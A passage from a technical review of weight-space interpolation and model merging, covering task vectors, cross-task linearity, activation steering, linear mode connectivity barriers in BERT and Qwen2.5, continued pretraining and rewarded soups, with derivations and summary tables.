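Adding two task vectors at strength λ thus gives a model whose features are the average of those of two models, each with one edit at strength 2λ. If the plot labels are right, the transformer tests described earlier used endpoints at strength 0.4, so they covered sums with λ = 0.2. Ilharco and colleagues found that the best results usually came from λ between 0.3 and 0.5. Testing that range would require endpoints at strengths from 0.6 to 1.0.

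For subtraction, the base is the midpoint between θ0 + λτ and θ0 − λτ, so CTL between those two gives

f(θ0 − λτ) ≈ f(θ0) − [f(θ0 + λτ) − f(θ0)].

The bracket is the change that adding the edit makes to the features, and subtracting the edit reverses it. Zhou and colleagues checked this relation in the vision transformers and T5, again at λ = 0.4, and found the same near-zero deviations as for addition. Subtraction is the harder test because the endpoints lie in opposite directions from the base. If a feature is quadratic in the weights, the subtraction formula is off by λ²τᵀHτ, twice the error of the first-order Taylor expansion at the same strength.

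Subtracting a task vector from the base moves the features past the base's own, to the side opposite the fine-tuned model's. If the later layers respond linearly, a score that fine-tuning raised by 3 falls to 3 below its base value, and the skill disappears only if the base relied on that score. Ilharco and colleagues describe the subtracted model as losing the information specific to the task, which is not quite what the formula implies, because the base's features do not contain the change made by fine-tuning. They also found that subtraction removes less of a skill when fine-tuning has improved it less, which fits the formula. A model that already shows a behaviour strongly may therefore be hard to correct this way, since further training on the behaviour changes little.

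### Replacing features inside the base model

A sum of weights produces an average of features, but that doesn't explain why the average is useful for both tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested this by "stitching" parts of different models together. They ran images through two edited ViT-B/32 models up to block 9, averaged their features, and passed the result to the remaining layers of the unmodified base. Across many strengths between 0.05 and 1, the stitched model did comparably well on both tasks. When they passed on the features of only one edited model, the stitched model could do only that model's task.

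So the averaged features keep enough of each edit for the base model's upper layers to use, even though averaging halves both edits. But no network in this test has summed weights, so the test supports only the claim that averaged features can give a model both skills. The claim that summed weights produce averaged features still depends on CTL.

The test for subtraction compared editing features with editing weights in ViT-L/14. The feature edit subtracted a task's feature change from the base's features at block 19, and the base's upper layers finished the computation. As λ grew, accuracy on the unwanted task dropped sharply, while accuracy on the pretraining task hardly changed. Accuracies on both tasks were similar when the block 19 features came instead from a model with the task vector subtracted from its weights.

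### Why a sum needs more than an average

The base θ0, the fine-tuned models θ1 and θ2, and the model θ0 + τ1 + τ2, which adds both task vectors at full strength, form a parallelogram. The midpoint between θ1 and θ2 is its centre, so the summed model lies in the same direction from the base but twice as far away. Good interpolation between θ1 and θ2 is evidence about the region around that midpoint, not about the summed model.

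Much of the success of adding two task vectors is the success of averaging the two fine-tuned models. At λ = 0.5, the two procedures are identical, since θ0 + ½(τ1 + τ2) = ½(θ1 + θ2). Ilharco and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the accuracy of the averaged models and that of ensembles of the same two fine-tuned models.

With more edits, sums and averages diverge. One can always write a sum of k edits at strength λ as an average of k models with one edit each:

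θ0 + λ(τ1 + … + τk) = [(θ0 + kλτ1) + … + (θ0 + kλτk)]/k.

If CTL holds for these k models, the merged features are close to the average of f(θ0 + kλτi). But the models in this average have edits of strength kλ, whereas a user wants to know how edits of strength λ combine. To get from one to the other, each edit's effect must grow in proportion to its strength all the way to kλ:

f(θ0 + kλτi) ≈ f(θ0) + k[f(θ0 + λτi) − f(θ0)].

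Substituting this into the average cancels the factor k and leaves the base's features plus the sum of the separate changes at strength λ. On this account, to combine k edits, the model must behave linearly out to kλ along each edit, and CTL must hold between the models at that distance.

Theorem 4.3 of Zhou and colleagues, which splits the merged output into the k + 1 terms given earlier, contains nearly the same condition. It assumes CTL between all pairs of singly edited models with strengths from −β to β. Since the base counts as one of the averaged models, an edit of strength αi enters the average at strength (k+1)αi, so every αi must lie between −β/(k+1) and β/(k+1). With β = 1, the assumption covers everything up to the fine-tuned models themselves:

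| Number of edits, k | Largest strength the theorem permits, β = 1 | kλ for λ = 0.3 | kλ for full-strength edits | Distance of the merged model from the base, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 2.7 | 9 | 0.9 |

The last column is in units of one task vector's length, assuming that the task vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other. For k = 1, the theorem describes only the first half of the path from the base to the fine-tuned model, as an average of the two ends. With four edits, each can have at most a fifth of its full strength, and with nine, at most a tenth. If we assume only the range that the transformer tests covered, β = 0.4, the limits for one, four and nine edits fall to 0.2, 0.08 and 0.04 of full strength.

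People routinely exceed these limits when they merge models. Merging eight task vectors at λ = 0.3 requires linearity out to a scale of 2.4. *DisTaC* (2025) scaled the task vectors of ViT-L/14 by factors from 0 to 3 on the same eight tasks. Accuracy fell sharply beyond 1, and at 3 it was below the base model's on every task. Averaging the features of eight such damaged networks is therefore unlikely to explain why a merged model works well.

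The last column of the table suggests a better explanation. Eight orthogonal edits at λ = 0.3 put the merged model only about 0.85 task vector lengths from the base, closer than any of the fine-tuned models. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, and its proof relies on models much further from the base than the merged model. The merged model can behave well even if those distant models don't.

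### The interaction between two edits

A direct calculation avoids the distant models. Take one feature that is quadratic in the weights, with gradient g and Hessian H at the base. The interference between two edits of strength λ is what remains of their joint effect after one subtracts their separate effects:

f(θ0 + λτ1 + λτ2) − f(θ0 + λτ1) − f(θ0 + λτ2) + f(θ0).

The constants and the terms with g cancel. The quadratic terms leave

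½λ²[(τ1 + τ2)ᵀH(τ1 + τ2) − τ1ᵀHτ1 − τ2ᵀHτ2] = λ²τ1ᵀHτ2.

Each edit's own curvature, τ1ᵀHτ1 or τ2ᵀHτ2, cancels because it is already part of that edit's separate effect. Additive effects therefore don't require linearity along each edit. Suppose the first edit changes only u1 and the second only u2, both starting from zero. A feature equal to u1² + u2² is curved along each edit, yet the effects add exactly at any strength. If the feature is u1u2 instead, it is linear along each edit, but the entire joint effect is interference.

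For features that are not quadratic, the interference equals λ² times the average of τ1ᵀHτ2 over a parallelogram, with H evaluated at each point. The parallelogram's corners are the base, the two edited models and the model with both edits. Interpolating between the two edited models covers only one of its diagonals.

A small interpolation error doesn't guarantee that this term is small. With both models at strength s, the gap derived earlier becomes, at the midpoint,

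gap = −⅛s²[τ1ᵀHτ1 + τ2ᵀHτ2 − 2τ1ᵀHτ2].

Here the interaction is combined with the curvature along each edit, and the two can cancel. In the earlier case, where two task vectors have the same component along the only curved direction, the gap is zero, but adding both vectors at full strength produces an interference of τ1ᵀHτ2, which can be arbitrarily large.

Even without cancellation, the interaction grows quickly with strength. Suppose each full-strength edit alone changes the features by a vector of length 1, in perpendicular directions and in proportion to its strength, and that their interaction has length 0.5:

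| | Midpoint of two models at strength 0.4 | Sum of two full-strength edits |
|---|---|---|
| Error due to the interaction | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Length to compare it with | 0.57, the distance between the two models' features | 1.41, the predicted change from the base |
| Relative error | 3.5% | 35% |

The midpoint error is ¼ · 0.4² · 0.5 = 0.02, so the full-strength error is 25 times larger in absolute terms and ten times larger in relative terms.

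The number of pairwise interactions also grows with the number of edits, from six for four edits to 36 for nine, and each interaction is multiplied by λ². The interactions partly cancel if they point in different directions, but this isn't guaranteed. Setting λ = 1/k for k edits, as in a plain average, keeps their total below half of one full-strength interaction of average size, however large k is. But it also reduces each edit to 1/k of its full strength.

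This also gives a reason to expect task vectors from short fine-tuning runs to combine well. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) proves that one epoch of gradient descent, in which the model takes one step on the whole dataset, produces a task vector equal to the negative gradient times the learning rate η. The sum of two such vectors is exactly the step that joint training on both tasks would take. After further steps, the results differ by a term of order η². Writing g1 and g2 for the gradients of the two losses, and H1 and H2 for their Hessians, the difference after two steps is, to that order,

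η²(H1g2 + H2g1).

It arises because joint training evaluates each task's gradient at a point that the other task has already moved.

*MergeMix* (2026) measured Hessian-gradient products for four kinds of data in language-model mid-training, the stage between general pretraining and post-training. Relative to the length of the gradient, the product of a domain's Hessian with another domain's gradient was smaller than the product with its own. The experiments with CLIP are consistent with this. Ilharco and colleagues found that merged accuracy on two tasks levelled off after a few hundred of the 2,000 fine-tuning steps, and that high learning rates harmed merged models more than individual ones.

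### Additive effects can still spill over

Even if the effects of all edits add exactly, each edit can still change the output on other tasks' inputs. Weight disentanglement rules this out. Suppose that, on an input from task 1, a model with only edit 1 scores the right answer 2 points above the next-best one, and each other edit lowers this lead by 0.3. With four edits in total, the lead is 1.1, but with nine it is 2 − 8 · 0.3 = −0.4, and the model answers wrongly even though the edits don't interact. If the side effects had random signs, they would typically add up to only about 0.3·√8 ≈ 0.85, and the model would usually still answer correctly.

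Real edits have such side effects, and their size depends on the model. Ilharco and colleagues found that fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on one of the eight tasks lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 48.2% on average, and to 39.1% when the task was recognizing traffic signs. The accuracy of the larger ViT-L/14 fell only from 75.5% to 72.6%. Some side effects are useful. For instance, adding the task vector for MNIST can improve recognition of house numbers.

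Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, analyses the resulting damage in terms of loss. Let θ1 be a minimum of task 1's loss, and let H1 now be the Hessian of that loss at θ1. If the loss is quadratic, adding τ2 at full strength raises it by

½τ2ᵀH1τ2.

The vector τ1 doesn't appear in this expression, so the angle between the two task vectors makes no difference. A full-strength sum of two edits preserves performance on task 1 when τ2 avoids the directions in which task 1's loss is curved. Ilharco and colleagues observed that vectors for different tasks are nearly orthogonal and suggested that this limits interference, but ordinary orthogonality doesn't guarantee that τ2 avoids those directions. The angle does matter for averages, where task 1's loss rises by ⅛(τ1 − τ2)ᵀH1(τ1 − τ2).

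In a linearised network trained with squared error, the training penalty of Porrello and colleagues reduces τ2ᵀH1τ2. In a small transformer study, Moayedikia found that the full measure, computed from curvature estimates, ranked merges by the damage they caused, but no better than the plain distance between the merged and fine-tuned models.

*AdaRank* (2025) provides some evidence that side effects matter more than interactions. It splits each task vector into components, ordered by size, and estimates how adding them changes the combined loss over several tasks. The largest components interacted with each other most strongly, as the product form predicts. But when it added a single component, most of the change in loss came from the first-order term, which is present even if no two edits interact.

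Weakening every edit reduces its side effects along with its intended effects. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) stores each task's edit as a matrix and adds the matrices instead of task vectors. At a fixed strength of 0.5, performance on the combined tasks kept improving as more were added, but unrelated abilities declined. Dividing the strength by the number of tasks nearly eliminated this decline. With eight tasks on a large CLIP model, accuracy rose by 0.50 points on CIFAR-100 and fell by 0.32 on ImageNet, but the average gain on the eight tasks shrank to 4.08 points.

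### When a weight edit equals a shift in activations

If weight edits act by adding changes to features, we might be able to add those changes directly instead of editing the weights. Activation steering does this by altering a model's activations while it runs. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (March 2026), Adila, Cooper and colleagues worked out when the two approaches agree.

They start with the gated feed-forward layer of models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. For incoming features h, it computes

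Wd·m, with m = φ(Wgh) ⊙ (Wuh),

where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. To first order, changing h by Δh and changing the matrices Wg and Wu affect the output in the same way, with WgΔh and WuΔh taking the place of ΔWgh and ΔWuh. A change to the last matrix adds a term, ΔWd·m, that has no counterpart when one shifts the layer's input. Shifting the layer's output can supply it. Shifting the features after the whole block, once the block has added its input back in, can also reproduce changes to the attention layer.

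This match requires the steering vector to vary with the input, because a weight change contributes ΔW·h, which depends on the features h. The simplest kind of steering adds the same vector every time, so Adila and colleagues train a small module in every block that calculates the shift from the current features. With trained parameters equal to at most 0.04% of the model's, this method's average accuracy over six benchmarks was within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A single fixed vector per block fell short of full fine-tuning by 1.7 to 4.7 points. They trained the modules on the tasks rather than to copy the fine-tuned models, so similar accuracy does not show that the two methods compute the same function.

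In some cases they cannot. For example, a block that outputs x + ReLU(x), where x is a single number, has slope 1 for negative x and slope 2 for positive x.

| Change to the block | Slope for negative x | Slope for positive x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Rescaling the ReLU part through its output weight | always 1 | any value |
| A shift proportional to the block's output | any value b | always 2b |
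| Both | any value | any value |

Changing the weight doesn't affect the direct path from x, while the shift rescales both parts together. Adila and colleagues prove a general version of this for blocks whose internal features stay fixed. In some of their tests, training both kinds of change together gave higher accuracy than training either alone, once they forced the two to work in separate directions.

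The agreement is also limited to small changes, as they point out, and the gated layer makes it easy to see what a first-order account omits. Suppose one edit changes Wg by A and another changes Wu by B. Their interference in m is exactly

[φ((Wg + A)h) − φ(Wgh)] ⊙ (Bh).

Suppose the first edit raises one hidden unit's gate φ(Wgh) from 1 to 1.5, and the second raises Wuh from 2 to 3. Each edit alone raises the product of the two from 2 to 3, so adding the two shifts predicts 4. With both weight edits applied, the product is actually 1.5 · 3 = 4.5.

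## Models from one base that do not interpolate well

The approximations in the last two sections hold only if fine-tuned models stay in a well-behaved region around their base, and some models leave it. In one set of experiments, changing the random seed was enough to create a barrier between two models. In others, a barrier appeared only with a high learning rate or after a long run of further pretraining.

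### Text classifiers that split into groups

Neyshabur and colleagues found no barriers between image classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained network, but Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found some between text classifiers. They compared copies of BERT, a pretrained text encoder, fine-tuned on three tasks: 100 copies on MNLI; 100 on QQP, where the model decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates; and 48 on CoLA, where it decides whether a sentence is acceptable English. The copies for each task had the same training data and settings and differed only in the random seed, which determined the order of the data and, for MNLI and QQP, the initial values of the new classification layer on top of BERT.

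For every pair, they measured the loss on held-out examples at steps of one tenth along the line, then computed a "convexity gap", the most that the loss rises above a chord joining any two points on the loss curve. Suppose the loss is 0.50 at both ends, falls to 0.40 a fifth of the way in from each end, and reaches 0.55 in the middle. The ordinary barrier is 0.05, measured from the ends, but the convexity gap is 0.15, measured from the two low points.

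If the logits mixed linearly, the gap would be zero by the convexity argument given earlier, so a large gap means that they do not mix linearly.

The MNLI models formed two groups, with 12 models in the smaller one. Gaps were mostly small within a group and large between the groups. The groups also behaved differently on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts. For example, "The doctor thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will predict that it does. The corresponding test for QQP contains questions with rearranged words, and the one for CoLA contains sentences from linguistics papers not used in the training data.

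| Task | Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | ordinary examples (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS, shared words (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | ordinary examples (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | rearranged words (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | ordinary examples (correlation) | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | new sources (correlation) | 0.537 | 0.576 |

MNLI is the clearest case. The two groups were nearly equal on ordinary examples, but no model in the smaller group scored above about 16% on HANS. Even the larger group's 30% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so its models still take the shortcut, but less often. They also did worse than the smaller group on another part of HANS, which tests whether a model wrongly accepts that a sentence implies any complete phrase within it. For example, "If the dog barked, the cat ran" does not imply "The dog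 barked". Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group uses sentence structure, while the smaller one treats a sentence as an unordered set of words.

The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. The QQP groups differ by only 0.012 on the rearranged questions, and the split is sharper on ordinary examples. The QQP barrier may separate slightly better models from slightly worse ones that use the same strategy. On CoLA, the smaller group is a single model, which happened to generalise better than the other 47.

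With these proportions, such barriers are easy to miss. Two randomly chosen MNLI models come from different groups about 21% of the time, and a random pair of CoLA models includes the outlier about 4% of the time. The T5 models described earlier did connect after fine-tuning on MNLI with different data orders, but a few pairs are not enough to rule out a similar split. The split matters more when averaging many models, because ten randomly chosen MNLI models would have roughly a 74% chance of including both groups.

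The new classification layer may be part of the cause, because it starts from different random values in each MNLI and QQP run. When Juneja and colleagues trained this layer alone first and the whole network afterwards, the gaps shrank and the clear grouping disappeared. But the CoLA runs differed only in data order, so a barrier can arise even when the classification layer starts from the same values. The order of the hidden units does not seem to be a cause, since the units within each attention head were already aligned when checked with a matching method.

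Longer fine-tuning did not remove the split. On QQP, some models near the boundary drifted towards the larger group, but those well inside the smaller group moved further into it. Longer pretraining may help, since RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer, formed no clear groups on MNLI. The gaps between its models were still about as large as those between the BERT models.

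### Networks that rely on different cues

The BERT results suggest that a barrier can separate models that solve a task in different ways. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested this idea by controlling what networks could rely on. They added a box of 3 by 3 pixels to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depended on the class, so that a network could find the class without recognising the object. They trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks with the box in some or all of the images, then fine-tuned each network for 100 epochs on images without boxes. They examined the line between each network's weights before and after fine-tuning, with the units reordered to match.

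On images with boxes, the two networks stayed connected if the learning rate was small or moderate and only some of the original training images had boxes. A large learning rate produced a barrier. A box that predicted the class perfectly also produced a barrier, even when the learning rate was small.

To find out which cue a network used, Lubana and colleagues moved the box to a random position or replaced the image behind it. Connected networks reacted similarly to these changes, so fine-tuning on clean images had left the reliance on the box largely intact. Disconnected networks reacted differently. For example, a network fine-tuned with a large learning rate ignored the box.

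The result for the perfect cue is simple to explain, because a network that can get every answer from the box learns almost nothing about the objects. The shared checkpoint therefore contains little that is useful for the new task, and both networks start fine-tuning nearly from scratch. The result for large learning rates is harder to interpret, because large steps also move the weights further and can damage the pretrained features. Either effect could create a barrier even if the cue stayed the same.

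Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same kinds of change to the input leave their losses unaffected. They conjecture that two networks with no linear connection, even after accounting for symmetries such as reordered units, must be mechanistically dissimilar. Connected networks can still use different cues. They point out that any two perfect solutions of a purely linear model y = Wx interpolate perfectly, whichever parts of the input they use.

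They warn that fine-tuning which stays connected to the original network may not remove its unwanted behavior. This warning relies on the converse claim, that networks using different cues are not connected. They prove the converse for a toy network with one hidden ReLU layer whose output is the plain average of its units. The proof requires that the two solutions fit the data perfectly and use cues of different complexity, measured by the number of straight pieces needed to separate the classes.

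The central step can be reconstructed as follows. If every network on the line also fits the data perfectly, the output for each training input stays constant along the line. Each ReLU unit's contribution is a convex function of α, and convex functions can add up to a constant only if each is linear. So no unit can switch on or off along the line, which is the weak additivity condition from the proof of layerwise linear feature connectivity (LLFC). Networks that use cues of different complexity need units that switch on for different inputs, so no reordering of the units can satisfy the condition. In an ordinary network, where some output weights are negative, the bends of different units can cancel, so this argument fails.

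Lubana and colleagues also tried to change which cue a network relies on by deliberately creating a barrier. Their method fine-tunes the network on 2,500 clean images with two extra terms in the loss. One term raises the loss on the line back to the original network. The other brings each class's average features for images with the cue closer to its average features for images without it. The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks originally trained on data with the cue in 60% of images. On CIFAR-100, the cue was the box's colour as well as its position.

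| Dataset and method | Clean images | Cue randomised | Cue intact, image replaced (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, without the barrier term | 75.8% | 69.3% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-10, both terms | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary fine-tuning | 44.4% | 12.8% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-100, without the barrier term | 44.7% | 17.5% | 81.6% |
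| CIFAR-100, both terms | 42.7% | 36.4% | 14.6% |

On CIFAR-100, the network kept relying on the box unless the barrier term was present. On CIFAR-10, matching the features achieved most of the improvement without the barrier term. Forcing a barrier can help change what a network relies on, but it is not always necessary.

### Instruct models and continued pretraining

Some kinds of further training change a language model's weights much more than others. Wang (2026) compared the transformer blocks of base models with those of models derived from them in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*. For each block, Wang averaged two measures over the weight matrices: the cosine similarity between the base and derived matrices, and the norm of their difference divided by the norm of the base matrix.

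In eight pairs of base and instruct models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, the cosine between their weights was at least 0.99. The mean relative distance ranged from 0.006 for Mistral-7B to 0.156 for Llama-3.2-1B. The Coder and Math derivatives of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba made by continued pretraining, were much further from their base, with cosines between 0.53 and 0.75. The relative distance for the 7B Coder model was 0.83. Wang gives distances of 0.36 and 0.47 for the 1.5B Coder and Math models, but matrices of equal length with those models' cosines would be about 0.77 and 0.97 apart. Wang probably calculated the smaller figures by dividing by the sum of both matrices' lengths.

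Two models can compute the same thing even when their weights have low similarity. When Wang randomly reordered the feed-forward units of one Qwen2.5 block, the cosine similarity between its weights and those of the instruct version fell from about 1 to 0.002, but the block's function did not change. The loss along the line between two models is more informative. Wang measured it on Wikipedia text for seven pairs, and the table shows the highest loss on each line minus the loss of the derived model.

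| Base and derived model | One block interpolated (worst block) | All blocks interpolated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 0.002 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 0.006 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | 2.76 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Math | 6.52 | 7.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Coder | 9.09 | 6.73 |

For the first four pairs, the loss fell steadily from the instruct model to the base model, by 0.04 to 0.09 in total. Any rise above a straight line between the two endpoint losses must be smaller than that total, so these pairs have no significant barrier on this text.

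The large numbers in the last three rows are probably not barriers. Wang describes interpolating only the transformer blocks. The token embeddings, final normalisation and output layer apparently kept the derived model's values, as they do in the memory-saving model loader that Wang built on the same comparison. If so, the line ends at a hybrid, with the base's blocks between the derived model's embeddings and output layer, rather than at the base model.

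The losses for Llama-3.2-1B support this reading. They rise from 3.22 at the instruct end to 5.91 at the "base" end, which means that perplexity rises from 25 to about 370. GPT-2 Small, with about a tenth as many weights, had a perplexity of about 25 on Wikipedia text in the experiments of Ilharco and colleagues. The two models tokenize text differently, but that could not explain such a large gap, so the "base" end cannot be the intact base model. Loss on the line is also highest at that end, so there is no barrier relative to the worse endpoint.

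The same applies to the Coder and Math models, where the total rise from one end to the other matches the peak in the table. The single-block tests have a similar problem because they end with one base block inside an otherwise derived model. These results show that the parts of the models are no longer interchangeable. By contrast, most joined networks worked fairly well in the pairs with linear features that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023. This difference makes linear features unlikely for Qwen2.5 and its Coder version, but the tests do not measure a barrier between two good models. *Task Vector Descent* provides better evidence of such a barrier, because it found that mixtures of the two models were less accurate than both endpoints.

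### When continued pretraining keeps the connection

Continued pretraining does not always have this effect. Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, trained copies of OLMo 2 language models further on mathematics, instructions, code or general text, and interpolated between the copies. Each copy received 20 billion more tokens, or 10 billion for the 13B model. The base models had received from 20 billion to 5 trillion tokens of pretraining.

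They plotted each mixture's mathematics accuracy against its score for reading comprehension or general language ability. The chord between two models in such a plot shows the scores one would get by sending each question at random to one model or the other. A mixture is better than this simple alternative only if it lies above the chord.

When the 1B model was pretrained on only 20 billion tokens, the interpolated models that involved the mathematics copy fell below the chord. With 400 billion tokens they lay roughly on it, and with 4 trillion slightly above it. For the larger models, the interpolated models were clearly above the chord. But plotting one score against the other leaves out the mixing weight α, so points on the chord do not show that behaviour changes in proportion to α. At every size, interpolation did worse than training one model on a mixture of the data.

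The amount of further training offers a way to reconcile these results with those for Qwen2.5. According to Alibaba, the base Qwen2.5 models saw up to 18 trillion tokens, and the Coder models a further 5.5 trillion. That is 275 times as much further training as the OLMo copies received. The amount relative to the original pretraining fits the results even better:

| Base model | Original pretraining | Further training | Further training as a share of the original | Quality of the mixtures |
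|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 20 billion tokens | 20 billion | 100% | below the chord |
| OLMo 2 1B | 400 billion | 20 billion | 5% | near the chord |
| OLMo 2 1B and 7B | 4 trillion | 20 billion | 0.5% | above the chord |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 trillion | 10 billion | 0.2% | above the chord |
| Qwen2.5 and its Coder version | up to 18 trillion | 5.5 trillion | about 30% | below both endpoints |

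This pattern agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining strengthens cross-task linearity (CTL). A longer first run may settle more of the network's internal organisation, so that further training rearranges less of it. But the table combines very different experiments, and several other explanations are possible.

The OLMo bases differ in more than the length of their pretraining. Borodin and colleagues trained the smaller-budget models on a 100-billion-token sample of web text, so the 400-billion-token run used repeated data. The 4-trillion-token checkpoints came from the OLMo team. Models with longer pretraining were also better at the tasks, and the same weight error can affect accuracy differently when a model barely solves a task.

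The learning rate is another possible cause. Borodin and colleagues began the further training at the low rate on which pretraining had ended, and reduced it to zero. A run that raises the rate again could move the weights much further with the same number of tokens. The OLMo experiments also interpolated between two specialised copies, while the Qwen experiments interpolated between a base and its derivative. If two copies move equally far from their base in perpendicular directions, they end up about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the base. The OLMo experiments therefore got good results even though their comparison was harder in this respect.

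The kind of data also matters. In *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023) further pretrained RoBERTa on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order, for 12,500 steps each. They then fine-tuned the original and updated models on one task, classifying relations between chemicals and proteins, and interpolated between the fine-tuned models. Performance dipped only slightly near the midpoint, whereas it fell sharply between two independently pretrained models.

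The dip hardly changed between 2,500 and 12,500 steps of biomedical training. It was larger for the model that had finished two domains than for the one that had finished all four, even though the second had trained for longer. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the domain, and they note elsewhere that news is the closest of the four to RoBERTa's original data. The amount of training therefore can't be the only factor, at least in runs of this length.

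The distinction between post-training and continued pretraining is also not enough to explain why some models interpolate poorly. Wang found a relative distance of 0.61 between the first Gemma 2B model and its instruct version, compared with 0.05 for Gemma 2. So an instruct model can move far from its base, but Wang did not measure the loss along the line between them. To separate these factors, someone would have to continue pretraining one base on one kind of data, with a fixed learning rate schedule, and interpolate at regular intervals up to trillions of tokens.

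### Does a shared base guarantee a connection?

Yang and colleagues state as a theorem that two models fine-tuned from one pretrained model stay in the same basin of the loss, whatever their tasks and training settings. They deduce that any two such models have linear mode connectivity. They credit the theorem to Neyshabur and colleagues, whose evidence came from experiments on image classifiers, not from a proof covering all tasks and settings.

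The BERT models contradict the general claim even when they are fine-tuned on the same task with recommended settings. The CoLA outlier is not open to the objection that the runs began with different classification layers, as the MNLI and QQP runs did. Lubana and colleagues' learning-rate experiments contradict the part of the claim about training settings. Qwen2.5-Coder is another counterexample if continued pretraining counts as fine-tuning.

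The deduction also depends on the convexity assumption discussed earlier. Without that assumption, the basin could be shaped like a horseshoe, and the straight line between its two tips would leave the basin.

The two-weight network with output w2·w1·x shows how chance alone can lead two runs to different solutions. Suppose the base weights are (0, 0) and the new task is to output 4x. The gradient at the base is zero, so the first small random disturbance decides whether the weights grow towards (2, 2) or (−2, −2). Both solutions compute 4x exactly, but their midpoint is the base, which outputs zero for every x. A barrier on the straight line between two models therefore need not mean that they rely on different cues, which is why the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues has to allow for symmetries.

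A weaker statement is true. Let −κ be the lowest value that the second derivative of the loss takes anywhere on the line between θ1 and θ2, measured per unit of distance. If κ is positive, the loss rises above the chord by at most

κ|θ1 − θ2|²/8,

and if κ is zero or negative, it does not rise above the chord at all. A shared base usually helps by keeping |θ1 − θ2| small, but it places no limit on κ. The distance can be calculated from the weights alone. To find κ, one has to evaluate the loss along the line, and at that point one could simply measure the barrier.

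## Interpolating between language models with different post-training

Wang found no significant loss barrier on Wikipedia text between several base models and their instruct versions. But a model can predict ordinary text well and still answer questions oddly, so low loss doesn't show that behaviour changes smoothly with α. When researchers interpolated between models trained on different rewards, average scores changed gradually. The change was far more abrupt when they interpolated between models that answer directly and models that reason first.

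### Trading one reward against another

Developers often tune a language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Because people disagree about what makes a reply good, developers can train on a weighted average of several rewards, but each new weighting requires a new training run. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) instead trained one model per reward and interpolated the models' weights afterwards.

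The language experiments used LLaMA-7B, already fine-tuned to follow instructions. For summaries of Reuters news and Reddit posts, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored factual accuracy. For technical questions, film reviews and an assistant's replies, the reward models all measured whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training, so their rewards conflicted less.

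Rame and colleagues extend linear mode connectivity (LMC) to rewards by requiring, for every reward R,

R(αθ1 + (1−α)θ2) ≥ αR(θ1) + (1−α)R(θ2).

In plots of one reward against the other, the interpolated models lay on a curve above the chord, the straight line between the two specialised models.

A simple calculation gives such a curve. Suppose each specialised model scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, and each reward falls with the squared distance from the model trained on it. The mixture then scores 1 − (1−α)² on the first reward and 1 − α² on the second. At the midpoint it scores 0.75 on both, compared with 0.5 on a straight line between the two models' scores. The scores in this example change smoothly but not linearly with α. When Rame and colleagues trained image-captioning models on two text-overlap metrics, one metric changed linearly with α and the other quadratically.

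For the two summarisation tasks, they also trained models on various weightings of the rewards. They compared the two curves by the area between each curve and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better:

| Task | Interpolated weights | Mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Interpolation was about 8% worse on news and 1% better on Reddit, with only two reinforcement learning runs per task. Rame and colleagues also prove a limit on how far interpolation can fall short of the best possible model when the rewards are quadratic and curved along the same axes. In the example above, the midpoint's average reward is 0.75. If the two rewards' curvatures differ by at most a factor of two in every direction, no model could average more than 0.78. If they differ by up to a factor of ten, no model could average more than 0.92.

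The method needs models that share a starting point, and Rame and colleagues expect it to do worse when rewards conflict strongly. In captioning, training on mixed rewards beat interpolation when one metric was METEOR, which conflicted with the others. Interpolating through a model trained on both rewards also gave better trade-offs than interpolating directly between the specialised models. The theory covers only users whose preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards, and a flawed reward model can still mislead training.

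The replies in the language experiments were also very short, between 16 and 32 tokens. Even so, individual replies changed abruptly as the weights changed. In summaries of a story about vigilante mobs in Malawi, the model mentioned nine deaths only when the weight on the accuracy model was 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. The average reward can change smoothly even when individual texts gain or lose whole statements.

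### From direct answers to long reasoning

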